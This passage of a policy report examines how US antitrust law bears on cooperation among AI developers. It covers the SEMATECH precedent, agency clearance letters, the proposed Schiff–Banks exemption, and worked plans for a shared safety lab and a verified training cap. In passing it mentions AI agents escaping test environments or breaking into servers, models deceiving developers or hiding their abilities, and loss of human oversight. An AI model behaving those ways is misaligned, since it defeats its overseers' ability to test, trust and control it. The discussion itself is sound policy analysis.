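American chipmakers regained the lead from Japan in the early 1990s, and many people in the industry gave SEMATECH some of the credit. G. Dan Hutcheson, the head of VLSI Research, said that before SEMATECH, each new generation of smaller chips required 30% more research spending than the last, and that this increase fell to 12.5% soon after SEMATECH began.

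But several other things also helped American companies. The dollar had fallen, which made their products cheaper abroad. A 1986 trade agreement restrained Japanese competition, and Japan later went into recession. The market was also moving from memory chips, where Japanese companies were strongest, to microprocessors, where Intel led.

The timing also suggests that SEMATECH did not start the recovery. The industry's profits began to improve in 1988, when SEMATECH had just begun operating and could hardly have affected what members' factories produced. SEMATECH may have helped the recovery continue, particularly by supporting equipment suppliers. In 1992 GAO found that American companies had largely stopped losing market share, but it could not tell how much of this was due to SEMATECH.

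### Members that left and companies that never joined

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three objected that it had shifted from developing manufacturing processes towards funding equipment companies. The shift made cooperation easier for most members, but it drove out some that had joined for the original programme.

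Small companies complained that they had never had a real chance to take part. T.J. Rodgers, the chief executive of Cypress Semiconductor, called SEMATECH an "exclusive country club" of large chipmakers. GAO's *Federal Research* (September 1992) reported the views of executives from ten companies outside SEMATECH. Most said they had not joined mainly because they could not afford the $1 million minimum. Their companies had generally benefited only slightly, if at all, although five of the ten thought SEMATECH was improving the American industry's position at least moderately.

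Members' early access to equipment caused the most resentment. Taxpayers were helping to pay for machines that smaller American companies could not buy for a year. Suppliers also disliked the restriction because they needed to sell worldwide to survive. In 1991 SEMATECH dropped the restriction and kept only its members' right to order and receive new machines first. Members then had less reason to pay for membership, since competitors in the United States and Japan could soon buy the same equipment. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership that would give small companies access to parts of the programme.

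The government had never decided when its support should end. DARPA wanted to phase out SEMATECH's dedicated funding after 1992, but Congress renewed it. In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would give up federal funding, which ended by mutual agreement in fiscal year 1996.

The members kept paying, and contributed more than before. Flamm and Wang regard this as the best evidence that SEMATECH was useful to its members. But the continued payments do not show that the companies would have founded SEMATECH without public money. DARPA believed that federal funding had been critical in 1987, when many experts doubted that the companies could cooperate at all.

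SEMATECH began working with foreign companies in 1995 on technology for larger silicon wafers. In 1999 it reorganised as International SEMATECH, and a few years later it had eight American and five foreign members.

### The semiconductor roadmap

From 1992 the American chip industry also published a technology roadmap. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, organised it with help from SEMATECH, universities and the government. Engineers from competing companies and their suppliers estimated when each new generation of chips would arrive and listed the technical problems they had to solve by then, including some with no known solution. Companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in the late 1990s, and the international version continued until 2016.

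The companies needed a shared timeline because no chipmaker could introduce a new generation of chips alone. Each generation depended on dozens of suppliers, and a new lithography machine was little use until the right chemicals and measuring tools were ready. A supplier that finished its product several years early might run out of money before anyone bought it.

For two decades, direct competitors met openly to discuss how fast their technology would advance. But the roadmap was a forecast, and no company promised to wait for its dates. A chipmaker that could move sooner was free to do so and had good reason to try. The roadmap is therefore an imperfect precedent for Amodei and others who want AI developers to coordinate their pace.

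The industry sped up. In the early 1990s SEMATECH set a goal of shortening the time between chip generations from three years to two, and MIT Technology Review reports that companies achieved this from the mid-1990s. The 1994 roadmap projected chips with 0.18-micron features for 2001, but the 1997 edition moved the date up to 1999.

A plaintiff could still have argued that a shared forecast encouraged companies to slow down, because nobody has to hurry if everyone expects the next generation in three years. The Justice Department had made a similar argument against the carmakers, accusing them of planning a common date for their pollution controls. The chipmakers' best answer was that they kept beating their own dates. They could also say that the roadmap was public and covered general technical needs, without revealing when any company would release a particular product.

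AI developers could write a similar roadmap for safety. It would estimate when models might acquire dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into power grids, and list the tests and safeguards that should exist by then. Outside evaluators could use it to decide what to build first. An independent body should collect the developers' forecasts and publish only combined estimates.

Such a roadmap would be much easier to defend under section 1 than an agreement on when developers may train or release a model. However, it could make the race worse. If the developers publish a date by which they expect AI systems to improve themselves without human help, each may try to reach that point sooner.

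### Lessons for a shared safety laboratory

A shared laboratory for AI safety would probably do best to start with things that every developer needs and none competes to sell, such as secure test environments and standard tests for cyberattack skills. These resemble the chipmakers' equipment because each developer can use them without showing its rivals how it trains its models.

Each developer could run the common tests on its own computers and send the results to the laboratory, as the four chipmakers did with GCA's machines. The laboratory then might not need to hold anyone's unreleased models. Outsiders would need a way to check that each developer had run the tests properly, because a company has more reason to hide a dangerous model than a faulty machine.

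SEMATECH's mix of permanent staff and staff on loan from member companies would also suit a safety laboratory. Permanent employees could handle sensitive results, while those on loan could take what they learned about testing back to their own companies. Developers might be reluctant to lend their best safety researchers, as the chipmakers were at first, so the laboratory's director should be able to ask for people by name.

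Sharing costs may suit safety research less well than it suited chipmaking. Irwin and Klenow's result, if it is right, was good for chipmakers, because there is little point in 14 companies running the same test on the same machine. Safety researchers may benefit from some duplication, since teams that use different methods can find different flaws. If developers used a shared laboratory as a reason to cut their own safety teams, they might miss more flaws. They could promise to maintain a minimum level of safety research outside the laboratory, but it would have to be low enough for smaller companies to afford.

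Smaller developers should also pay less to join. SEMATECH's minimum dues kept out companies that might have benefited, and its early rules put those companies at a further disadvantage by giving members a head start on new equipment. A safety laboratory has even less reason to give its members a head start, because a rival's unsafe model can harm people who have never used a member's product. It should let any developer use its safeguards immediately. Some companies would then use them without paying dues, which is a good argument for public funding.

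The government could also ask for a proper plan in return for that funding, as DARPA did. SEMATECH had a clear target in 0.35-micron chips, and its board could see when a project was late. The laboratory would need goals as easy to check, such as detecting a specified kind of hidden behaviour in test models by a certain date. Congress should decide at the start what would justify ending the funding, which it failed to do for SEMATECH.

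SEMATECH is a weaker model for basic research among direct competitors. According to the summary of a National Science Foundation award, listed on Grantome, SEMATECH mainly ran short-term projects of one to three years to help equipment suppliers, and it provides no example of long-term research among rivals. The joint ventures that the Advanced Technology Program funded seem not to have broken even, perhaps because too many of their members competed for the same customers.

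Some of the most important questions in AI safety, such as how to tell whether a very capable model is deceiving its developers, may take more than three years to answer. The most useful research could also reveal the most about how developers build their models.

Members of a safety laboratory might also have less reason to use what it produced. A chipmaker that installed a better machine could make more chips at lower cost, whereas an AI developer that adopts a stronger safeguard may end up with a slower or less useful model. Companies could therefore ignore the laboratory's work even if it succeeded technically. Customers or regulators would have to give developers a reason to use it.

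SEMATECH's purpose was to help its members advance faster, which made it easy to defend under antitrust law. A safety laboratory that made testing quicker and cheaper might likewise lead developers to release new models sooner. That would strengthen their antitrust defense, but it would disappoint anyone who had supported the laboratory as a way to slow them down.

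## Asking for clearance: agency guidance, review letters and the argument over a new exemption

Developers that register a shared laboratory under the National Cooperative Research Act reduce the damages they might owe, but they do not learn whether the government considers the laboratory lawful. They can ask the Justice Department or the FTC before they start, and both agencies can answer under existing law. The answer restrains only the agency that gives it, so some supporters of cooperation want Congress to write an antitrust exemption for AI developers, which current and former enforcers mostly oppose.

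### Business review letters

In a business review letter, the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. To request one, companies write to the head of the antitrust division, describe their plan, and enclose the contracts and an account of any oral agreements. The department, which does not give clearance orally, may reply that it has no present intention to sue, warn that it might, or decline to take a position.

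The department reviews only proposed conduct. A letter could approve a future exchange of test results among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not the safety talks they have already held. The letter would also cover only the companies that joined the request, so a developer that entered the exchange later would have to request its own.

Requests for these letters and for the FTC's equivalent "often take months", according to Just Security. In 1992 the department announced a faster track for joint ventures and information exchanges, aiming to respond within 60 to 90 days of receiving the necessary documents. That is still too slow for urgent warnings but fast enough for a permanent testing programme.

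The department can still sue after issuing a favourable letter, though it says it has never brought a criminal case over conduct that a company had fully disclosed in its request. The letter does not bind the FTC, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. If one of them sues, the judge may find the department's reasoning persuasive, as Mondaq notes, but the company still has to defend the case.

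Asking for a letter also has risks. The department publishes the request together with its answer, and normally releases the supporting documents 30 days later unless the company shows good reason to keep them secret. If the company withdraws the request, the department can keep the documents and use them in an investigation. Developers that asked for a letter about a joint slowdown would give plaintiffs a written description of the agreement.

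Later administrations may also see a letter differently. In 2015 the department told IEEE, an engineering association that writes the standards behind Wi-Fi, that it did not intend to challenge changes to the association's patent rules. In 2020, under new leadership, it wrote again, criticising the rules and warning against treating the earlier letter as an endorsement. The next administration downgraded the 2020 letter to a comment. The department never sued, but IEEE could not treat the question as settled.

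AI developers would be asking for clearance from a division whose leadership keeps changing. Its head left in February 2026, and Omeed Assefi was running it in April. President Trump nominated Adam Candeub for the permanent job in July, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward was in charge by September.

### FTC advisory opinions

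Companies can instead ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. The commissioners answer only if the question is new and substantial or of significant public interest. Otherwise, staff may answer. The FTC normally refuses to advise on hypothetical plans or on conduct that a government agency is investigating.

An opinion from the commissioners is firmer than a business review letter in one respect. The commissioners promise not to act against a company that disclosed all the facts and relied on their advice in good faith, as long as it stops the conduct promptly if they withdraw the advice. They make no such promise about a staff opinion. Neither kind of opinion binds the Justice Department, the states or private plaintiffs.

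### The seven-day letters of 2020

The agencies can move faster when they want to. On 24 March 2020 they promised to answer requests about public health in the pandemic within seven days of receiving the information they needed. Eleven days later the Justice Department sent its first letter under the new procedure, to five medical distributors that included McKesson and Cardinal Health. The distributors wanted to work with FEMA to find protective equipment and medicines and send them where they were most needed. The department accepted the plan on the understanding that the companies would not use the work to raise prices or reduce output.

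In July the department wrote to six drug companies, including Eli Lilly and AstraZeneca, about their plan to share information on the factories and materials needed to make antibody treatments. The companies had to prepare for large-scale production before anyone knew which treatments would succeed. They kept prices out of the exchange.

The letter that came closest to approving a cut in output went to pork producers in May. Slaughterhouses had closed because workers were ill, and farmers had pigs they could not sell. The Justice Department accepted a plan for the producers' association to work with the Agriculture Department on killing surplus pigs humanely. The plan did not include an agreement on how many pigs to raise.

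Officials could answer quickly because nobody doubted the emergency and other federal agencies were already involved. An exchange of findings about how AI agents escape from test environments could meet similar conditions, especially if government AI testers took part. But the antitrust agencies have not promised AI developers an answer within seven days, and none of the 2020 letters let competitors hold back a product they could have sold.

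### The cybersecurity precedent

A company does not need its own letter if the agencies have already published their view of the conduct. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC published their view on sharing cybersecurity information, after hearing that lawyers were advising companies not to warn competitors about attacks. The agencies said that antitrust was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They said they would apply the rule of reason and saw little danger in exchanges of technical details such as malware signatures, which they distinguished from exchanges about prices, output or business plans.

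The statement relied partly on a business review letter from 2000, in which the department had accepted a plan for electricity and gas companies to warn one another about security threats. The agencies had therefore held this view for 14 years, but lawyers were still cautious.

Congress went further in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Under the act, private companies acting for cybersecurity purposes do not violate antitrust law by exchanging "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures, or by helping one another prevent and investigate attacks. The exemption covers federal antitrust law and state antitrust laws consistent with federal law. It does not permit price fixing, market division, boycotts, or the exchange of customer lists or information about "future competitive planning", which would include release dates.

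The act probably covers some safety work already. A developer whose agents had broken into another company's servers could tell its rivals which weakness the agents exploited. The act less clearly covers sharing a prompt that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, since the prompt may not threaten the security of any computer system. It is also harder to apply to distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of another, as Chinese companies have done with American models. The act's definition of a cyber threat excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, so developers would have a stronger case for sharing information about copiers who hacked into accounts.

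Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act covers research shared between AI developers, but would prefer an express AI provision because that coverage is uncertain.

The act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. Its original term ended in September 2025, and it has lapsed twice since (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The September stopgap law set the current expiry date (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). At the end of November, Congress had not agreed on another stopgap, although the White House had suggested one that could run to 31 March (CBS News, *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*).

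A longer extension depends on the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the version the House passed would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. In July the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against when 60 were needed. If the act expires, companies keep its protection for exchanges they made while it was in force, but they would be wise to stop new ones that depend on it.

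| Form of reassurance | What a company gets | Who can still sue |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's present intention | The FTC, states, private plaintiffs, and the department if it changes its mind |
| Opinion from the FTC's commissioners | A promise not to act over good-faith reliance until they withdraw it | The Justice Department, states and private plaintiffs |
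| Opinion from FTC staff | The staff's view | All of the above, and the FTC itself |
| 2014 statement | Both agencies' general view of sharing technical threat data | States and private plaintiffs, and the agencies if they change their view |
| 2015 act | An exemption from federal antitrust law and consistent state laws | Anyone, but only over conduct outside the exemption |

### The missing guidelines

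Companies planning other kinds of cooperation used to start with the agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and did not publish a replacement. They said the guidelines relied on outdated methods and did not address technologies such as AI and pricing algorithms, according to the American Action Forum. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

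The guidelines had contained two "safety zones" in which the agencies would ordinarily not challenge a collaboration. One covered participants that together had no more than 20% of each affected market, a share the leading AI developers would probably have exceeded. The other covered joint research when at least three independent efforts outside the collaboration could do closely comparable work. Two developers studying how to detect deception in models might have qualified if enough rivals were able and willing to do similar research. Neither zone covered agreements that are illegal per se, so a naked agreement to slow down would not have qualified.

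Since the withdrawal, companies can no longer cite the guidelines as current government policy. The withdrawal did not change earlier court decisions, though, and lawyers can still use the guidelines to learn how to analyse a joint venture.

In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines and asked for comments. The Mercatus Center asked for clear guidance on joint research, standards, safety testing and other AI cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) asked the agencies to restore the 20% zone, with a 25% zone for joint research. Companies whose share later rose above 25% would keep their protection for two more years, as they do in the European Union. ICLE also asked the agencies to confirm that they would apply the rule of reason to work on safety standards that is open to all companies on equal terms. Others, including RAND and the Council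 on Strategic Risks, which both study security, also asked for guidance on AI.

As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have published new guidelines or any guidance on safety cooperation among AI developers. In September, Woodward said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement to deal with AI (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). The Justice Department published AI guidance on 3 December, but it concerns how prosecutors judge a company's own compliance programme, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

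### The case for an exemption

Amodei asks for a waiver because a developer that slows down alone loses ground, so all developers may move faster than any of them thinks wise. Antitrust law makes it risky for them even to discuss a common limit. A narrow waiver would let them discuss one, and the government could take part or set conditions.

Felstead makes a different argument, that companies may avoid even joint work that would survive in court, because a lawsuit would cost money and damage their reputations. This applies to pooled safety work as well. The agencies acknowledged in their 2000 guidelines that perceived hostility alone could deter useful cooperation. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicted in 2024 that without guidance or a safe harbour, cautious company lawyers would allow hardly any cooperation between ordinary employees of rival developers.

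Chris Meserole's testimony about the Frontier Model Forum is some evidence that this has happened. He said its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, which had helped shrink the American lead over foreign models from 12 to 18 months to 4 to 6 months. The Center for a New American Security has listed information that companies could usefully share to detect distillation, such as suspicious accounts and patterns of behaviour.

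This evidence is limited because much of it comes from the companies, which would benefit from an exemption. Just Security concedes that personal rivalries and competitive pressure may also keep them from cooperating, and antitrust law can be a convenient excuse for not sharing valuable information. Still, Meserole was describing work that protects his members' own business, so they had good reason to want it.

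Just Security gives two examples in which developers might have to agree on a delay. An executive order asks developers to let the government examine new frontier models for 30 days before release. Several developers might be willing to allow 90 days, but only if their rivals did the same. Developers might also want to limit a powerful new model to trusted customers at first, so that foreign companies cannot copy it. This would achieve little if a rival put a comparable model on general sale. In both examples the developers would agree to restrict supply, although the government might welcome it.

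Congress has granted a temporary exemption for a social purpose before. In 1990 it gave television companies three years to agree on voluntary guidelines about violence in their programmes, as long as they did not organise a boycott. The major networks published joint standards in December 1992, and the exemption expired as scheduled a year later. Supporters of an AI exemption can cite it as a counterexample to the railways, whose wartime immunity became permanent after 1945. But the networks agreed on what to show and remained free to make as many programmes as they liked.

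### The Schiff–Banks bill

The main proposal before Congress is the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two members of the House.

The bill would protect developers that share information or help one another to address any of six risks:

- theft or weaponisation of a model, including by distillation, by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, when it seriously threatens national security;
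- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- certain serious dangers to critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or switch off an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers;
- weak security that could let outsiders reach a model and create one of these dangers, or that one of the four countries exploits.

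The bill would protect developers that share information, and also those that agree to delay developing or releasing a model to address one of the six risks. Developers agreeing to a delay would have to notify the Justice Department first, but would not need its approval. Press accounts, such as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, describe the bill as a narrow exemption for sharing information.

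The protection would be an antitrust defence. A company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a listed risk. This would be hard to prove for a slowdown, because a pause also saves each developer money. Companies would need internal controls on how they used what they learned from rivals. The department could seek a court order against anticompetitive conduct, and a judge could stop even a good-faith effort that was likely to make the risk worse.

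Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, officials must approve an agreement and supervise it. Under the Schiff–Banks bill, the companies would decide when to slow down, and the government would have to go to court to stop them. This would let companies act much faster, but it also gives the bill's opponents a good reason to resist the provision on delays even if they accept the rest.

According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, Bloomberg reported in September, citing one unnamed person, that Congress had added the bill to the annual defence bill. If so, the bill, like the cybersecurity act, depends partly on that stalled legislation.

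### The case against an exemption

Ferguson responded to the companies' requests on 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said. In business, a moat is a lasting barrier that keeps competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for both regulation and an exemption.

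Ferguson's objection is understandable because large developers can afford outside evaluators, secure computers and compliance staff that a start-up may not be able to pay for. If those developers could also agree on how fast to develop AI, they would face less competition from one another, and a new competitor would have to meet rules they had helped to write. PYMNTS reports that lawmakers and smaller technology companies have raised similar concerns. Supporters of relief can reply that Ferguson's argument is mainly about regulation and slowdowns, and that it has much less force against an exemption that would let a start-up receive the same safety warnings as everyone else.

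Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, argued that existing law could deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and contained no exemption for AI. On this view, a developer already has reason to be careful because it can be sued or fined if its product hurts people. The threat of lawsuits and fines is a weaker deterrent for the disasters that worry Amodei, since the damage could exceed what the company could pay.

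Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division at the same time, said that AI companies did not have to coordinate to make their products safe, and that genuine joint work on safety and security needed no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". He is probably right about most such work. But he and Khan led the agencies that withdrew the 2000 guidelines, so companies can fairly complain that the two made it harder to know which joint work is legal.

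The companies have critics in both parties. David Sacks said they needed nobody's permission to slow down, which supports the case against a waiver, but only for a company that acts alone. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, would likely oppose a waiver because he has long wanted tougher antitrust law for large technology companies. In 2021 he proposed banning acquisitions by companies worth more than $100 billion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they accept some cooperation and propose a structure for safety talks.

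### Does pooled safety work need protection?

Supporters and opponents of an exemption mostly agree that the law already allows competitors to test models together and warn one another about dangers. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company did not need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. Supporters worry that company lawyers will forbid lawful work because they cannot be sure it is lawful. A Just Security article says the 2015 cybersecurity act may not have changed much of what was legal, but was useful because it made the law clear.

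On 17 September, Woodward gave the developers a chance to test this, saying that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting and that none had asked for one. The lack of requests weakens the claim that antitrust law was the main obstacle, since asking for a meeting takes little effort. However, a lawyer might have advised against raising a question that could lead to an unwelcome answer. On 7 October, Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

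Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) took a position between the two sides. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested "prompt (!)" replies to requests for business review letters and advisory opinions. Another thought a standards organisation could handle safety within existing law. The Chamber, a business lobby, published the unsigned answers on 17 November. It did not say how many experts answered, so their views are useful mainly for their reasoning.

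Agency guidance would probably be enough for most joint safety work. Company lawyers could rely on it, and the agencies could revise it as the technology changed. It would not stop private suits; the *Buist* plaintiffs filed theirs the day after Woodward spoke. But customers would struggle to show they had lost money because two developers told each other about a security flaw, and developers that register their joint research can already limit the damages. An exemption would be most useful for urgent warnings that neither a registered project nor the 2015 act covers.

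### Should anyone be able to license a slowdown?

The agencies cannot make a slowdown lawful by issuing guidance, because only Congress can create an exemption. To issue a favourable letter, officials would also have to decide that a safer technology justified reducing competition. One of the Chamber's experts objected to this, doubting that the agencies had the skill to make that judgement or that the *Professional Engineers* decision allowed it. The expert also feared that companies would soon ask for other social goals to count.

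The Chamber had asked about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Some experts who saw no need for an exemption answered mainly about legitimate safety cooperation, so they may not have meant that companies should be free to slow down together. One wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, because the developers had shown that they would not keep it safe on their own. Another warned that industries had used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards, as prosecutors accused the carmakers of doing.

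Lehane cited airlines as a precedent for OpenAI's safety talks. They are a good precedent for pooling work, since they contribute flight data to a shared safety programme set up by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But the government has a different role in cutting flights. A 2003 law lets the Transportation Secretary call airlines to a meeting about reducing flights at severely congested airports. After airlines discussed the problem at one such meeting in August 2004, the FAA itself chose and ordered a limit of 88 scheduled arrivals an hour at Chicago's O'Hare airport for most of the day.

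Amodei's request for the government to "mediate" could lead to something similar for AI. That would address some of Ferguson's concerns, because officials could hear from smaller developers before setting a limit. But officials would also need the power to impose the limit, which no agency clearly has. A binding legal duty to pause would remove the problem of competitors agreeing among themselves, but Tam notes in *United States* that the bills that would require ways to suspend dangerous AI systems have not become law.

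## Two worked plans: a shared safety programme and a verified slowdown

Suppose four competing US developers decide to cooperate in early 2027, before Congress has passed any new exemption. Under Plan A, they would pay for a joint laboratory that tests their models and reports any problems to all four. Under Plan B, if any of their models failed a specified test, all four would cap the size of their training runs for six months, and an outside auditor would check that they did. The plans are hypothetical, but the filing periods and approvals come from existing law.

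The developers should put the two plans in separate contracts, although there is an argument for linking them. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, the former Justice Department official, now argues that agreements to prevent catastrophic risk increase output and count as ancillary restraints. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the developers limited their options by talking about a slowdown, when they could have presented delayed releases as a side effect of common safety protocols. But if a court rejected these arguments, a single contract would expose the laboratory to the same lawsuit as the cap.

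### Plan A: a shared laboratory

Plan A would work best as a contract registered under the NCRPA, with a business review letter from the Justice Department for added protection. Section 708 would take much longer and require a federal employee at every meeting, and the work is probably lawful without it.

1. The developers sign a contract to study dangerous capabilities and safeguards. They name every subject they expect to cover, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception, because the limit on damages applies only to what they disclose. Each company remains free to train, release and price its models as it likes, and to do its own safety research.
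2. They send the contract to the Justice Department and ask for a letter. They exchange nothing yet, since the department reviews only proposed conduct.
3. Within 90 days of signing, they notify the Justice Department and the FTC, and supply a draft notice for the *Federal Register*.
4. The laboratory opens once the department has answered and the limit on damages has taken effect.
5. The developers report any change in membership within 90 days and file again if the laboratory takes on a new subject.

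One expert whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted thought a review letter "well suited to the issue", but had doubts about today's agencies. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, report that the Justice Department relaunched the programme on 8 July 2026 with an "open invitation" to companies. Four weeks later it withdrew a letter it had sent in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote their shares. Few companies will worry about losing a letter after 39 years, but the developers should make sure the laboratory could continue without one.

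An independent director, employed by none of the developers, should chair the meetings. The laboratory could invite the Commerce Department's AI testers as observers. An antitrust lawyer should approve the agenda, attend, and stop any discussion that strays from it. Developers should send safety and security staff, not product managers or sales staff. If someone mentions a release date, the lawyer should object and record the objection in the minutes, and those who heard the date should not pass it on.

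**Data.** FEMA's 2020 plan for protective equipment contains a useful list of competitively sensitive information, including prices, customer lists, sales forecasts, costs, inventories and unused capacity. AI developers should add release dates, the size and timing of training runs, and chip supplies. The laboratory should not collect any of this unless a test requires it.

Some tests will require confidential information from developers. To judge whether a model is hiding its abilities, for example, testers may need to know how the developer trained it. Only the laboratory's permanent staff should see that information, and they should store each developer's material separately. The other members would get a report that explains the failure, how to reproduce it and how to fix it, but leaves out the model's name and how close it is to release.

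The developers cannot solve the problem just by sending everything through a third party. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two federal appeals court decisions on pricing software, both of which depended on whether the software pooled competitors' private data. In February 2026 the UK's competition authority began investigating hotel chains it suspects of sharing information through a common data provider.

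Information could also leak through investors. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*, and also develops its own models. A developer should therefore keep laboratory reports from shareholders that compete with the other members. Holland & Knight also warn about trade secrets and export controls, which may restrict who can see a detailed report even when antitrust law allows the exchange.

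**Outsiders.** Any developer that accepts the confidentiality rules should be able to join, and fees should rise with revenue. Felstead suggests that shared computing power could help smaller companies run safety tests, so the laboratory could offer them some. It should also give its safeguards to companies that don't join.

The laboratory should publish its test methods but not certify models as safe to release. As aicentral notes, a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model passes it. Open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download and run, would be particularly exposed because they cannot monitor every user or recall a model. They would automatically fail a test that assumed they could.

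The contract should expire after three years unless the members renew it. A member could leave on 90 days' notice, but would still have to keep other members' secrets and report any serious failure it already knew about. If the department withdrew its letter, the laboratory should suspend the affected exchanges while its lawyers reviewed them.

### Plan B: a six-month cap

Plan B needs a voluntary agreement under section 708, because the NCRPA does not cover limits on members' own research and production, and a review letter cannot stop private suits. The Commerce Department would sponsor the agreement. The plan should use a narrow trigger to fit the definition of national defence. For example, the cap could take effect if a model takes control of a simulated power station in at least 10 of 100 attempts.

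The developers cannot start this process themselves, and they may struggle to persuade the government to do so. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that President Trump has attacked efforts by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. It also reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the companies would have to create an industry standards body without relying on the government to lead. The companies could set standards that way, but they could not make an agreement under section 708 without the government.

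If the President were willing, the steps would be:

1. The developers ask the government to begin, without negotiating terms among themselves.
2. The President finds that dangerous AI capabilities may directly threaten national defence, and delegates the work to the Commerce Secretary.
3. The Secretary gets the Attorney General's approval to consult the companies, consults the Attorney General and the FTC, and issues rules for the agreement.
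4. A Commerce official announces and chairs the meetings, with representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC present. The developers negotiate a general agreement on testing.
5. The Secretary certifies the agreement, and the Attorney General publishes the required finding.
6. Commerce and the developers set out the cap in a plan of action, which needs its own certification and finding.
7. If a model fails the test, Commerce starts the cap. Each developer stops any training run above the limit and sends proof to the auditor.

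The developers would have to sign both the voluntary agreement and each plan they take part in. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) did not allow companies that had joined to take any joint action until they had signed up to a particular plan. The auditor should sign Plan B's documents too, because the section 708 defence is open to "any person" who carries out an approved plan.

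Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* finds no reports of an Attorney General rejecting a proposed agreement, probably because officials settle their differences while drafting it. The developers should therefore take seriously any objections the antitrust lawyers raise at the early meetings. They should not start any joint limit before approval, even if the talks are going well.

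During the six months, the cap would bar members from using more computing power for a training run than the developer of the failed model had used to train it. The other three could still catch up to that size, so the cap would mainly hold back the developer whose model failed. That developer would have a strong reason to hide a failure, so the auditor should run the test. The developer's directors would also need to record why they accepted the cap, since Holland & Knight list fiduciary duties among the legal risks of such agreements.

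Commerce should decide whether a model has failed and whether to start the cap. Under FEMA's similar plan for equipment, companies could help assess what hospitals needed, but FEMA alone decided how to divide scarce equipment, and only when it expected a shortage that the market could not fix in time. If officials made the decisions in Plan B, the developers would also have better evidence of active supervision.

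The auditor would compare computing logs with chip and electricity use. It would send the details to Commerce and tell the other developers only whether each member was complying. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, agreed on 29 September 2026 to work with an "independent external auditor". Under that accord, the auditors assess each company's own safety controls. They might be able to check Plan B's logs too, but the President's signature on the accord does not replace the approvals in section 708.

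**Outsiders.** Membership must be reasonably representative of the industry, so Commerce should publish objective criteria for joining. In 2020 the medical device makers' association, AdvaMed, asked FEMA to include it in the pandemic agreement. According to MedTech Dive, FEMA replied that it would invite "any relevant organizations", which left the choice with officials. The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objecting to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing AI rules. Smaller developers should have seats at the meetings even if their training runs fall below the cap. Members that rent out computing power must not refuse it to non-members, because a refusal could be an illegal boycott.

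**Ending.** The cap would end after six months, or earlier if Commerce found that the developer had fixed the problem. Companies could leave FEMA's pandemic agreement on 15 days' notice, but they still had to fulfil obligations they had already taken on. The notice rule alone would let a developer leave a six-month cap after 15 days. Plan B could therefore let developers leave freely before a failed test but treat the full six months as an existing obligation once the cap began. The drafters would have to state this explicitly, because FEMA's agreement also required departing companies to stop all activities under it.

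### How long each plan would take

Plan A could have its limit on damages within 30 days of filing. The developers would probably need two or three months to negotiate the contract, and the Justice Department then aims to issue a letter within 60 to 90 days of receiving the documents. The laboratory could therefore realistically open in four to six months.

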